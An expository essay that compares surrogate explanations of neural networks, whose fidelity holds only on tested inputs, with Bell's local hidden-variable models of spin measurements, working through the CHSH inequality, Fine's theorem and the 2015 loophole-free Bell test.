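# Surrogate explanations that match a neural network only on tested inputs, compared with Bell's local models of quantum measurement

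## Surrogate explanations and the physics the comparison needs

A surrogate explanation is a simple model that imitates a neural network, so that people can read it instead of the network. For example, suppose an auditor has to check a network that approves or refuses loans. The network computes its output through layers of arithmetic, using numbers set by training, often many millions of them, so nobody can follow the calculation by eye. The auditor writes a short rule that approves an application if income is above a threshold and the applicant has missed no payment in two years. She runs the rule and the network on 10,000 applications, and their outputs match every time. She wants to know whether they will also match on the next application, which nobody has run yet.

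Physics has a version of this problem that is simple enough to solve exactly. In 1964 the physicist John Bell described simple models that reproduce every measurement on one quantum particle but only some measurements on a pair. He also proved a theorem about what such models can never reproduce.

### Surrogates, tested distributions and fidelity

The auditor's rule is a surrogate, a simpler model that people can read in place of the network it was built to imitate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, observes that most researchers in the field now use "explanation" to mean a separate model of this kind, which should replicate most of what a black box does. Rudin uses "black box" to mean a function that is either too complicated for people to understand or kept secret by its owner.

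Before looking at data, the auditor had settled on rules with two conditions. All such rules make up her surrogate class, the set of surrogates her method could produce. Another method might search all additive functions, or all decision trees up to a certain size. The choice matters because sometimes nothing in the class fits. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of an image classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The paper's method explains an image label by listing the patches that count for or against it, and no list of patches can express a tint that covers the whole picture.

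The 10,000 applications also came from somewhere, say from one bank's files for last year. The tested distribution is the distribution from which the auditor drew the inputs for her comparison. Call it D, call the surrogate s and the network f, and suppose that both put out a label such as "approve" or "refuse". Their disagreement on D is then

disagreement(s, f; D) = Pr[ s(x) ≠ f(x) ], where x is a random input from D.

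This is the probability that surrogate and network give different outputs on an input from D. In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) apply this quantity from learning theory to decision trees that imitate language models. They call one minus the disagreement "probabilistic fidelity". Fidelity in general means how closely the surrogate's outputs agree with the network's on a stated distribution. For numerical outputs, researchers usually replace the yes-or-no comparison with the average of (s(x) − f(x))² or with a correlation. A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists these and several more.

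The auditor estimates the probability in the formula from the share of agreements in a sample. Craven and Shavlik did this in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. They defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which a tree and its network gave the same classification, and reported values between 85.7% and 95.9% on four data sets.

The auditor's rule matched the network on all 10,000 test inputs drawn from D. If the two disagreed on one application in a thousand, 10,000 independent draws would miss every disagreement with probability 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about one in 22,000. The true rate of disagreement is therefore almost certainly lower, as long as she fixed the rule before she drew the test inputs. She then has good reason to expect a match on the next application if it also comes from D. But the next application may come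 from another country, or from an applicant who has worked out how the network behaves, and the calculation does not apply to applications that D does not describe.

An overall fidelity score can mislead even on inputs like those in the test. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small network to separate two groups of points in the plane and picked 50 points where the network was almost undecided between them. Around each one, he scattered random points, fitted a logistic model to the network's outputs there, and tested this surrogate on fresh points from the same scatter. The mean squared difference between the surrogates' probabilities and the network's was 0.054 over the whole scatter. Within a distance of 0.3 from the point being explained, it was 0.109, about twice as large. Only 4.3% of the test points fell that close, so the larger errors there had little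 effect on the overall average. Because the two figures describe different distributions of inputs, a fidelity score means little unless one knows which inputs were used to compute it.

Untested inputs may lie in states that the data has few examples of, as with a published rule about as short as the auditor's. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, studied a learned controller that pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top. Their smallest surrogate pushes right exactly when the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 (on a scale from −2 to 2) and its angle is at least −0.071 (on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5). The rule is lopsided, which they attributed to the data. The cart tends to start by moving left, so states in which it moves right were "relatively unexplored".

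In the same experiment, two larger trees with similar fidelity performed very differently. Bastani and colleagues built one with their own method and the other with a standard algorithm. Their tree agreed with the controller on 86.8% of test states and the standard tree on 83.8%, but when each tree controlled the cart, theirs scored 190 out of 200 and the standard one 35.6. A likely reason is that each push by a tree affects its next input, so one wrong push leads to a state that the controller would rarely have reached, and the test set held few such states.

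Fidelity also differs from accuracy. A surrogate with high fidelity copies the network's mistakes along with its successes, and it can still miss what made the network worth using. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found several cases in which surrogates tracked a network closely but predicted the real data worse than plain linear models trained without using the network. Matching outputs also doesn't establish that the surrogate and the network produce them in the same way. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tried language models as stand-ins for one another and found that models with the same answers often differed in which parts of the text those answers depended on.

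Rudin goes further and argues that explanations of this sort "must be wrong". If a surrogate matched the network completely, it could replace the network. If it matches on 90% of inputs, it misdescribes the network on the other 10%, and nothing marks which inputs those are. The argument is sound for the full range of possible inputs, except, as Rudin grants, when the network was simple enough to read all along. It does not rule out a perfect match on a limited tested distribution. The auditor's rule matches the network on all 10,000 of her inputs, so they don't show where it fails, if it fails.

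### The main kinds of surrogate

Methods differ in their surrogate class and in how much of the input space one surrogate has to cover. A survey of safety methods by Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, separates local surrogates, which hold only near a particular input, from those that approximate the network more globally. Most surrogates in the current literature belong to one of these kinds:

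- Linear fits around one input: a weighted sum of a few features that approximates the network's output near that input.
- Decision trees and rules: a chain of if-then questions that sorts inputs into the same classes as the network.
- Circuits: a subset of the network's own components that, researchers claim, carries out one task.
- Networks with simplified or replaced layers: a copy of the network in which something easier to read takes over part of the work.

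The best-known linear method is LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. It makes many altered copies of the input, such as a text with some words deleted, and records the network's output on each. It then fits the weighted sum to those outputs, counting the copies nearest to the original most heavily. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a good fit near one input does not imply a good fit elsewhere, because a feature that matters near that input may not matter for others.

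A circuit is made of the network's own parts, but it still stands in for the whole network, and researchers still check it on a chosen set of inputs. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers draw the network as a graph of components and connections, collect prompts that define a task, and search for a small part of the graph that is enough for the task. One such circuit in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, keeps 3.56% of the connections. With all the other connections set to zero, it still ranks the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence of a task about who receives something from whom. The prompts are the tested distribution, as the applications were for the auditor.

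Simplified networks keep the original network's overall design but make some part of it coarser, for example by rounding internal values to a few typical ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found that simplified networks tend to match the original on familiar inputs and less well on new kinds. A replacement model swaps some parts out altogether. *Circuit Tracing*, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2025, replaces certain layers of a language model with transcoders. A transcoder is a sparse module (only a few of its units are active at a time) that learns to predict a layer's output from that layer's input.

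Researchers report the fidelity of replacement models much as Craven and Shavlik did for trees. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters picks the same most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original in 98.7% of cases, tested on 50 prompts for each stage of the process under study. The score is high, but the test covered a small distribution of text and doesn't show how often the two models would agree on other kinds.

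Transcoders never predict their layers perfectly, so in the most extreme variant, researchers calculate the exact error on one prompt and add it back as a constant. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the resulting model behaves identically to the original network on that prompt but isn't guaranteed to on any other. Its fidelity is 100%, but the tested distribution contains only that prompt. This restriction does little harm when people use the model to study how the network handled the prompt. However, the score doesn't show how well the model would predict the network's next output, because the added constants would have forced a match however poor the transcoders were.

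### Spin, settings and hidden variables

The physics starts from a measurement with two possible results. Electrons and some other particles have a property called spin, which behaves a little like the axis of a tiny magnet. To measure it, a physicist picks a direction, called the setting, turns a magnet to point that way, and sends the particle through to a pair of detectors. Whatever the setting, exactly one detector fires. Physicists write the two results as +1 ("up") and −1 ("down"), and no value in between ever occurs.

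In most cases quantum theory predicts the average of many results, but not which of the two results will come next. Suppose a physicist prepares many particles so that each would certainly give +1 along the vertical, and measures them along a direction tilted by 60 degrees. The theory gives an average of cos 60° = ½, which means +1 in about three quarters of the runs and −1 in the rest. A system like this one, with two distinguishable states, is called a qubit. The spin of one electron is a standard example.

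Two particles can also be entangled. Quantum theory then assigns a state to the pair, and no pair of separate descriptions, one for each particle, contains everything in that state. The important case is the singlet state, the entangled state of two particles whose spins always come out opposite when both experimenters measure along the same direction. In the experiment that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Argument and the Bell Inequalities* describes, a source sends one particle of such a pair to the left and the other to the right, and an experimenter on each side chooses a setting. Either side alone sees a fair coin, with +1 half the time for every setting. The pattern appears only when the two compare notes. If they multiply their results pair by pair and average the products, they get the correlation, and for settings a and b with an angle θ between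 them quantum theory predicts

E(a, b) = −cos θ.

At 0 degrees this is −1, so the results are always opposite. At 60 degrees it is −½, so the results are opposite in three out of four pairs. At 90 degrees it is 0, so knowing one result doesn't help you guess the other.

A hidden variable is an unobserved quantity that, together with the setting, would fix each result in advance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with dice. Somebody pulls a die from a hat, throws it once, and repeats this many times; six comes up in 55% of throws. The dice might all have the same uneven weight, with the result of each throw undetermined until the die lands. Or the dice might differ, each loaded so heavily that it can land on only one face, with 55% of them loaded for six. In the second case, the loading is a hidden variable. Both hats give the same frequencies, so you cannot tell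 from a record of the throws which hat the dice came from.

Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued in 1935 that quantum theory must be leaving something of this kind out. Put in terms of spin, their argument starts with the experimenter on the left measuring along some direction and getting +1. She now knows for certain that the particle on the right would give −1 along that direction. If her measurement cannot affect a distant particle, something on the right must already have fixed that result. Quantum theory contains no such quantity, so on this argument the theory is incomplete. The argument does not supply the missing quantity or show that any hidden variable could match all of the theory's predictions. Bell took up that question in 1964, and his original proof began from the same perfectly opposite results in the singlet state, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia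 of Philosophy's *Bell’s Theorem*.

An auditor with a short rule and a physicist with a hidden-variable model each have a simple account that reproduces something harder to understand on some of the possible tests. Both need to know what that success shows about the other tests.

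## Bell's local models for one particle and for a pair

Bell (1964), in *On the Einstein Podolsky Rosen Paradox*, gives three small examples before his general proof. The first two are his models of one particle and of a singlet pair. The third extends the pair model's agreement with quantum mechanics to every setting, but it lets one particle's result depend on the setting chosen for the other. All three have explicit formulas, so the size of any mismatch can be calculated with simple geometry.

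### One particle

A hidden variable for a spin could be as simple as a short list of predetermined measurement results. *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026), a graduate course in quantum mechanics, pictures the list as a cube with one result for each of three perpendicular axes. If a physicist prepares particles that always give +1 along the vertical axis, every cube holds +1 for that axis and a random +1 or −1 for each horizontal axis. The cubes then match the probabilities that quantum theory predicts for measurements along those three axes.

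For a setting between the axes, the course treats the three answers as the coordinates of an arrow, and the result is +1 if the arrow is less than 90 degrees from the setting. When the setting is halfway between the vertical and a horizontal axis, half of the cubes give +1 and the rest are ties, with the arrow at exactly 90 degrees. Splitting the ties evenly gives +1 in 75% of runs, whereas quantum theory predicts 85.4%. Measurements along the three axes alone would not have revealed this discrepancy.

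Bell's model has no such gaps. Let p be the particle's polarization, the direction along which a measurement is certain to give +1. Each particle carries a hidden unit vector λ, which is equally likely to point anywhere in the hemisphere centred on p. The obvious rule would give a measurement along a setting a the result sign(λ·a), which is +1 if λ lies within 90 degrees of a and −1 otherwise.

To find the average under this rule, call the angle between a and p θ. The result is −1 when λ lies in p's hemisphere but outside a's. That region is a wedge of the sphere's surface, like the peel on one segment of an orange, and it is θ wide. The whole hemisphere is a wedge 180 degrees (π radians) wide. So −1 comes up in a fraction θ/π of runs, +1 in the rest, and the average is

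(1 − θ/π) − θ/π = 1 − 2θ/π.

The obvious rule gives a result that changes linearly with the angle, but quantum theory requires the cosine of the angle. At 60 degrees, the rule gives ⅓ instead of cos 60° = ½.

Bell corrected the rule by applying it to a turned setting a′. This vector lies in the same plane as a and p, at an angle θ′ from p, and the result is now sign(λ·a′). The same wedge argument gives an average of 1 − 2θ′/π. It remains to choose θ′ so that

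1 − 2θ′/π = cos θ, or in degrees, θ′ = 90° × (1 − cos θ).

For a setting 60 degrees from p, θ′ is 45 degrees. The wedge of −1 results then takes up 45 of the hemisphere's 180 degrees, so −1 comes up in a quarter of runs and the average is ½, which equals cos 60°. For a setting at 30 degrees, θ′ is about 12 degrees, and a setting at 90 degrees is not turned. Settings beyond 90 degrees are turned away from p, so 120 degrees becomes 135. Since cos θ always lies between −1 and 1, every setting has a θ′ that makes the model's average exactly equal to cos θ.

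Bell chose the turning rule only because it produces the cosine, so the model does not explain why spins behave as they do. He concluded from it only that nothing rules out hidden variables for one particle.

Many physicists did not know that even one particle could have such a model, because a 1932 textbook by John von Neumann contained a supposed proof that hidden variables were impossible. *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (Bell, 1966) identified the weak step in that proof and gave another exact model of one spin as a counterexample. Bell had written this paper before his 1964 paper, but the manuscript lay in a drawer at the journal's office for over a year, according to *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* (Mermin, 1993).

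The weak step is von Neumann's requirement that the hidden values for each particle add up as the averages do. In quantum theory, the spin along x plus the spin along y equals √2 times the spin along the diagonal between them, so a measurement of the sum gives +1.41 or −1.41. The averages of the two spins add up to the average of the sum, but the hidden values can't, because two values of ±1 add up to −2, 0 or 2. They don't have to, since measuring along the diagonal takes a third orientation of the magnet, and nobody can carry out all three measurements on one particle at the same time. In Bell's models only the averages add up, which is all that experiments can check.

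Mermin calls von Neumann's assumption "silly" and notes that Grete Hermann had already objected to it in 1935. He also reports that Jeffrey Bub and Dennis Dieks think Hermann and Bell misread von Neumann. The dispute is about what von Neumann meant to prove and does not undermine the single-particle models.

### Other models of the same spin

Bell's rule is one of many that work. In a simpler version by Mermin, the hidden vector m can point anywhere on the whole sphere, and the result is +1 if m + p lies within 90 degrees of the setting a. The component of m along a is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and the component of p along a is cos θ. Their sum is therefore positive with probability (1 + cos θ)/2, which is the quantum prediction.

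In both of these rules the result depends directly on p, the direction in which the particle was prepared. Kochen and Specker (1967), in *The Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, found a model in which p affects only the odds of each hidden state. They described it as a mechanical device that one could almost build:

1. Take a ball and mark the point P on its surface that lies in the direction p.
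2. Hold a flat disk of the same radius above P, at right angles to the line from the ball's centre to P.
3. Put a particle on the disk and shake until it is equally likely to be anywhere on it.
4. Drop the particle straight down onto the ball. The point T where it lands is the hidden state.
5. To measure along a direction a, check whether T lies in the hemisphere centred on a. If so, the result is +1, and otherwise −1.

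Looking down on the disk shows why this works. When a is tilted from p by an angle θ of less than 90 degrees, the half of the disk on a's side always leads to +1. On the other half, the +1 region ends at half an ellipse, because the edge of a's hemisphere is a circle seen at a slant. The ellipse is as wide as the disk but squashed by a factor of cos θ, so it adds cos θ times the area of half a disk. The +1 region therefore covers ½ + ½ cos θ of the disk, which is three quarters at 60 degrees.

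After a measurement, a new point is marked on the ball, in the direction a if the result was +1 and opposite to it if the result was −1. Someone then shakes the disk again above the new point. The model thus covers a series of measurements on the same particle, which Bell's 1964 example did not. Kochen and Specker add that raindrops could replace the disk, so that "rain falling on a ball forms a classical model of electron spin".

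Bell's turned setting, Mermin's sum of vectors and the shaken disk use different hidden variables but give the same probabilities at each setting. Measuring spin along chosen directions therefore cannot show which of them is right, or whether any of them is. *Quantum realism and quantum surrealism* (2012) points out that, even for a single spin, Mermin's version cannot be extended to generalized measurements, a wider class that includes some with more than two possible results.

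Kochen and Specker also thought that matching the probabilities was too easy a test. For any theory, one can make a table that gives each measurable quantity a random value, drawn independently with the right probabilities. The table reproduces every probability, but because the values are drawn independently, it could list 3 for a quantity and 25 for its square. They therefore required that if one quantity is a function of another, its hidden value must be that function of the other's hidden value. The ball and disk pass this stricter test.

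### A pair in the singlet state

For two particles in the singlet state, Bell went back to the obvious rule and left out the turning. The source gives both particles the same hidden vector λ, which is now equally likely to point anywhere on the whole sphere. If the settings on the left and right are a and b, the results are

A = sign(a·λ) and B = −sign(b·λ).

The model is local because b does not appear in the formula for A, and a does not appear in the formula for B. It also matches the quantum predictions for each particle on its own. Whatever the setting on the left, λ falls in the hemisphere around it in half of the runs, so A is equally often +1 and −1. The same holds for B.

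The correlation is the average of A times B. If λ lies within 90 degrees of both settings or of neither, the results are opposite and the product is −1. The product is +1 when λ lies within 90 degrees of just one of them. Those directions form two wedges on opposite sides of the sphere, each as wide as the angle θ between a and b. Together they cover 2θ out of 2π, a fraction θ/π of the sphere. The correlation is therefore

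E(a, b) = −(1 − θ/π) + θ/π = −1 + 2θ/π,

again a straight line, where quantum theory predicts −cos θ.

| Angle between settings | Sign model | Quantum theory | Sign model minus quantum theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 45° | −0.500 | −0.707 | 0.207 |
| 60° | −0.333 | −0.500 | 0.167 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 180° | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The line and the cosine meet only at 0, 90 and 180 degrees. The difference between them is largest, at 0.21, where their slopes are equal. This happens when sin θ = 2/π, at about 39.5 and 140.5 degrees. At 39.5 degrees, the model gives opposite results for 78% of pairs, while quantum theory predicts about 89%.

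At the three angles where the curves meet, the sign model and quantum theory agree on how often each of the four combinations of results occurs, because each side alone gives +1 and −1 equally often and the correlation fixes the rest. Two experimenters who measured only along three perpendicular axes, pointing the magnet either way along each, would have six settings apiece and 36 combinations of settings. In every combination, the two settings would be 0, 90 or 180 degrees apart, so no one could distinguish the sign model from quantum theory using their data, however many pairs of particles they measured.

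Bell remarked that the only features of the quantum correlation "commonly used in verbal discussions of this problem" are perfect opposition along the same direction, perfect agreement along opposite directions, and no correlation at right angles. A simple local model reproduces all three, so arguments that used only these features gave no reason to think that local hidden variables fail.

Just above 0 degrees, the cosine is nearly flat, while the line rises from −1 at a constant slope. With settings one degree apart, the sign model gives the two particles the same result in one pair out of 180, but quantum theory predicts about one in 13,000. The model therefore predicts more than 70 times too many matching results. The correlations differ by only 0.011, however, so an experimenter who looked at the correlation alone could easily mistake the difference for noise.

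To show how closely the sign model imitates quantum theory, Bell compared it with a modified quantum theory in which the entanglement fades over time, leaving a mixture of pairs, each with its own random axis along which the two spins are opposite. The correlation weakens to −⅓ cos θ, which is −⅓ at 0 degrees, compared with −1 for the singlet state. Bell thought that experimenters would probably find the sign model harder to distinguish from ordinary quantum theory than this mixture.

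A calculation supports him. If both settings point in random directions, the root-mean-square difference from the quantum correlation is 0.15 for the sign model and 0.38 for the mixture. But the Pearson correlation coefficient between each model's curve and the quantum curve ranks the mixture higher, at exactly 1 compared with 0.995 for the sign model, because −⅓ cos θ is proportional to −cos θ. Researchers who score surrogates with this coefficient could likewise rank a less accurate surrogate higher.

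### Letting one result depend on the distant setting

The turning trick that worked for one particle also works for the pair, but it makes A depend on b, the setting for the other particle. Bell replaced a in the formula for A with a vector a′, turned so that its angle θ′ from b satisfied 1 − 2θ′/π = cos θ. The correlation −1 + 2θ′/π then equals −cos θ, and the model agrees with quantum theory for every pair of settings.

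For the single particle, the turn depended on p, a fact about how that particle was prepared, but here it depends on b, the setting that the other experimenter chooses, perhaps a long way off. Suppose all the vectors lie in one plane, with a at 0 degrees and λ at 100 degrees. If the distant setting is at 60 degrees, a′ must lie 45 degrees from it, at 15 degrees, which is 85 degrees from λ, so the result on the left is +1. If the distant experimenter chooses −60 degrees instead, a′ moves to −15 degrees, which is 115 degrees from λ, and the result on the left becomes −1, even though the hidden vector and the magnet on the left are unchanged.

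The experimenter on the left would not notice this effect, because λ is equally likely to point anywhere and A still comes out +1 half the time for any a′. Nobody could therefore use it to send a message without knowing λ. But Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen had wanted hidden variables so that each particle could carry its own results, whatever happened to the other. In this model A depends on the distant magnet, which Bell described as "just what we would wish to avoid".

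David Bohm had published a full hidden-variable theory with the same property in 1952. Its particles have definite positions at all times, and, as Mermin explains, the velocity of each depends on where all the others are at that instant. The theory makes the same predictions as quantum theory for every experiment. Hidden variables are therefore possible for pairs too, and the difficulty is in combining them with locality.

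### Systems with three or more states

Kochen and Specker's ball works because the spin of one electron has only two distinguishable states. For systems with three or more, they proved that no model can meet their stricter test. Their example is a helium atom in which the spins of two electrons combine into a total spin of 1. Measuring this spin along any direction gives −1, 0 or 1. In quantum theory, for any three perpendicular directions, exactly one of the three components is zero, and measuring the atom's energy once in a suitable electric field would show which.

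A hidden variable would have to determine in advance whether the component along each direction is zero. Any three mutually perpendicular directions must then include exactly one "yes". Kochen and Specker used a set of ten directions to show that a "yes" along one direction forces a "yes" along another 18 degrees away. Five such steps make 90 degrees, so two perpendicular directions would both get a "yes", which breaks the rule. The full argument uses 117 directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Kochen-Specker Theorem* lists later proofs that need fewer, including one with 33 directions and one with 18 for systems with four states.

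The proof assumes that the result for a direction does not depend on which two perpendicular directions are measured with it, an assumption philosophers call noncontextuality. Bell, who had found a similar proof independently, thought this too strong, because measuring different directions alongside the first requires a different apparatus, which might affect the result. The issue does not arise for a single electron spin, because nobody can measure it along two different axes at once, so no result has to fit into two different groups of joint measurements.

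Two separate restrictions therefore limit hidden variables. The Kochen-Specker theorem restricts which systems they can cover. It applies to a single object in any state, and a model can avoid it by letting a result depend on what else is measured. The restriction on the singlet pair concerns combinations of settings. Each particle has only two spin states and, taken alone, has an exact model for every setting. Hidden variables fail only when one compares the two sides at angles such as 45 degrees, and only if neither result may depend on the distant setting.

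Mermin connects the two by noting that noncontextuality follows from locality when the companion measurements take place far away. Bell's objection about the apparatus then no longer applies, because a distant magnet should not affect a result here, so the restriction on pairs is much harder to avoid. Bell's general proof established this restriction by ruling out every local rule. The sign model's failure at 45 degrees was not enough, since another local rule might do better there.

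## Why no local model fits every measurement on an entangled pair

Bell proved that no local model can fit every measurement on the entangled pair. His proof covers all local models at once because it uses only properties they share, including that each result is independent of the distant setting. Trying one rule after another could never have shown this, since each failure might only mean that the rule was a poor choice. The obvious rule for the single particle failed for that reason, and turning the setting repaired it. No similar repair to the sign model for the pair can work while keeping each result independent of the distant setting.

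### Bell's inequality

In Bell's local models, the hidden variable λ and the left-hand setting a determine the left-hand result, A(a, λ), which is either +1 or −1. Likewise, λ and the right-hand setting b determine the right-hand result, B(b, λ). Neither result depends on the distant setting, and the probability distribution of λ doesn't depend on either setting. Bell's argument assumes nothing else about λ, which can be a vector, a list of a million numbers or a set of functions, so making λ more complicated doesn't allow a local model to fit every measurement.

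The proof uses three settings, a, b and c:

1. When both sides measure along the same direction, the results are always opposite. So B(b, λ) = −A(b, λ), and the function A alone gives the results on both sides. The correlation E(a, b) is then minus the average of A(a, λ)A(b, λ).
2. It follows that E(a, b) − E(a, c) is the average of A(a, λ)A(c, λ) − A(a, λ)A(b, λ).
3. Since A(b, λ) is +1 or −1, its square is 1. The expression in step 2 therefore equals A(a, λ)A(b, λ) × [A(b, λ)A(c, λ) − 1].
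4. The factor in front of the bracket is +1 or −1, so it can change the sign but not the size. The size of the average is therefore at most the average of 1 − A(b, λ)A(c, λ), which is 1 + E(b, c).

The result is Bell's inequality:

|E(a, b) − E(a, c)| ≤ 1 + E(b, c).

With a at 0 degrees, b at 45 and c at 90, quantum theory gives E(a, b) = E(b, c) = −0.707 and E(a, c) = 0. The left side of the inequality is then 0.707, but a local model allows at most the right side, 1 − 0.707 = 0.293, so no local model can have all three quantum correlations. In the sign model, both sides equal 0.5, so it reaches the limit without exceeding it.

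A version of the argument by the physicist Eugene Wigner makes the conflict easier to see. Each λ fixes a value, +1 or −1, for each of three settings. If the values for the first and third settings differ, the value for the second must differ from at least one of them. The rate at which the first and third differ is therefore at most the rate for the first and second plus the rate for the second and third. An experimenter can check this limit because the two particles give the same result at two settings exactly when λ fixes different values for those settings. With settings at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, quantum theory predicts the same result in 6.7% of pairs when the two settings are 30 degrees apart. A local model that matches this prediction can give the same result in at most 13.4% of pairs when they are 60 degrees apart, but quantum theory predicts 25%.

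Bell's inequality also shows that every local model shares the sign model's problem at small angles. If b and c are one degree apart and a is at right angles to b, a local model that matches quantum theory for b and c allows a difference of at most 0.00015 between E(a, b) and E(a, c). Quantum theory gives a difference of 0.0175. Bell concluded that the correlation in a local model cannot be flat where it reaches −1, whereas the quantum correlation, a cosine curve, is flat there.

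Letting λ fix only the odds of each result does not help a local model when the results along the same direction are always opposite. Suppes and Zanotti (1976) proved in *On the Determinism of Hidden Variable Theories with Strict Correlation* that λ must then determine both results completely. If chance still played a part on each side, independently of the other, the two results would sometimes be the same.

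### The CHSH quantity

No laboratory produces perfectly opposite results, and Bell's proof depends on them in its first step. In 1969 John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt found an inequality that works without them. It uses two settings on the left, a and a′, and two on the right, b and b′. The CHSH quantity, which takes its name from their initials, is

S = E(a, b) + E(a, b′) + E(a′, b) − E(a′, b′).

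For any one value of λ, call the four results A, A′, B and B′. That λ contributes

AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

If B and B′ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. Each λ therefore contributes 2 or −2, so the average over all λ must lie between −2 and 2.

The proof relies on locality when it factors A out of the first two terms. If the result on the left could depend on the distant setting, A might have different values for b and b′. All four terms could then contribute +1, and S could reach 4.

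The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the proof in which λ fixes only the probabilities of results, so A and B stand for average results between −1 and 1. The absolute values of B + B′ and B − B′ still add up to at most 2, so the limit is the same.

Quantum theory breaks the limit when a is at 0 degrees, a′ at 90, b at 45 and b′ at −45:

| Settings | Angle between them | Sign model | Quantum theory |
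|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 45° | −0.5 | −0.707 |
| a and b′ | 45° | −0.5 | −0.707 |
| a′ and b | 45° | −0.5 | −0.707 |
| a′ and b′ | 135° | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| S | | −2 | −2.83 |

For the sign model, the absolute value of S is exactly 2 because the model's correlation changes linearly with angle. Quantum theory reaches 2√2, or about 2.83. Halliwell (2014), in *Two Proofs of Fine's Theorem*, rewrites S for the sign model in terms of the four angles. The limit of 2 then follows from geometry, because the angle between a′ and b′ cannot exceed the sum of the other three. Here that angle is 135° and the other three are 45° each, so it equals their sum. No other local rule could get closer to the quantum value of S.

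### Why approximation fails too

Bell also ruled out local models that come arbitrarily close to the quantum correlation without equalling it, and those that fail only at isolated settings no real magnet could hit exactly. He averaged the local and quantum correlations over small ranges of directions around each setting, so that errors at isolated points would not count. Let ε be the largest difference between the two averages. Averaging changes the quantum correlation by at most δ, which shrinks towards zero as the ranges narrow. The averaged local correlation is therefore within ε + δ of the unaveraged quantum correlation, −cos θ.

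The earlier proof still works, but it now has to allow for an error of ε + δ four times. One allowance is for results that are no longer perfectly opposite along the same direction. The other three are for replacing each of the three local correlations with its quantum value. At 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the quantum values broke Bell's inequality by 0.707 − 0.293, which is √2 − 1. The four allowances must cover this gap, so

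ε + δ ≥ (√2 − 1)/4 ≈ 0.104.

With narrow ranges δ is negligible, and every local model is then wrong by about 0.1 or more for some pair of settings.

The CHSH limit doubles this figure. Any local model misses the quantum value of S by at least 0.83, and S has four terms, each a correlation, so at least one correlation must be wrong by 0.207 or more. The sign model, which Bell used as a simple illustration, has a largest error of 0.211 at any angle, within 2% of the best any local model could achieve.

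### Fine's theorem

A violation of the CHSH inequality rules out a local model. In 1982 the philosopher Arthur Fine proved that the inequality can also be used to tell when one exists. Suppose experimenters have measured all four combinations of two settings on each side. Nobody can measure A and A′ on the same particle, so each run gives only a pair of results, such as A and B, and never all four. Fine's theorem states that a local model for the data exists exactly when a single joint distribution over A, A′, B and B′ gives the right frequencies for all four measured pairs. In this setup, such a distribution exists exactly when all eight CHSH inequalities hold. There are eight because the minus sign can go in front of any of the four terms and each sum has an upper and a lower limit.

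A joint distribution over the four results is enough to build a local model. Each result is +1 or −1, so there are 16 possible lists of results. The source picks one list at random, with the probability the joint distribution gives it, and sends the whole list with both particles. Each particle then gives the listed result for its own setting, so the model is local, with the list as its hidden variable.

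The harder part is to show that the eight inequalities guarantee a joint distribution. For data in which each side gets +1 half the time, Halliwell proves this with the sign model. He keeps its rule but lets its four vectors differ from the real directions of the magnets. He first lays the vectors in a plane so that three of the angles give the right correlations. He then folds the outer vectors out of the plane until the fourth angle also gives the right correlation, which is possible exactly when the inequalities hold.

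Passing the CHSH test therefore guarantees a local model only for the four measured combinations of settings. *New Bell-Type Inequalities for N > 4* (Suppes and Zanotti, 1991) shows that adding settings requires more inequalities. Itamar Pitowsky published a theorem in 1989 that gives the general condition, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it. For a local model to exist, the measured probabilities must be a weighted average of lists in which every event definitely happens or does not.

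### The experiments of 2015

Bell's theorem shows that local models disagree with quantum theory, but only experiments can show which is right. Bell raised the possibility that quantum theory's predictions hold only when experimenters set the magnets early enough for signals no faster than light to pass between the two sides. He called experiments that change the settings while the particles are in flight "crucial". Alain Aspect and colleagues carried out the first of these in 1982. Like many later ones, it agreed with quantum theory but left a loophole, because it ruled out local models only under an extra assumption.

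Two loopholes mattered most in Bell tests. The locality loophole is open if information about one setting could reach the other side before the measurement there ends. The detection loophole is open if many particles go undetected and the experimenters analyse only the detected ones. Closing both at once is difficult because more particles are usually lost when they are sent far apart.

Hensen, Bernien and colleagues solved this problem at Delft University of Technology in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (2015). They used one electron in each of two diamonds 1.28 km apart. Each electron emitted a photon entangled with it, and the two photons travelled to a station between the laboratories. A certain pattern of detections there signalled that the electrons were entangled with each other. If a photon was lost, the team just waited for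 the next signal, which came a few times an hour. Both electrons gave a result after every signal, so the team had no trials to discard. Light needs 4.27 microseconds to cover the distance, and each side chose its setting and finished its measurement within that time.

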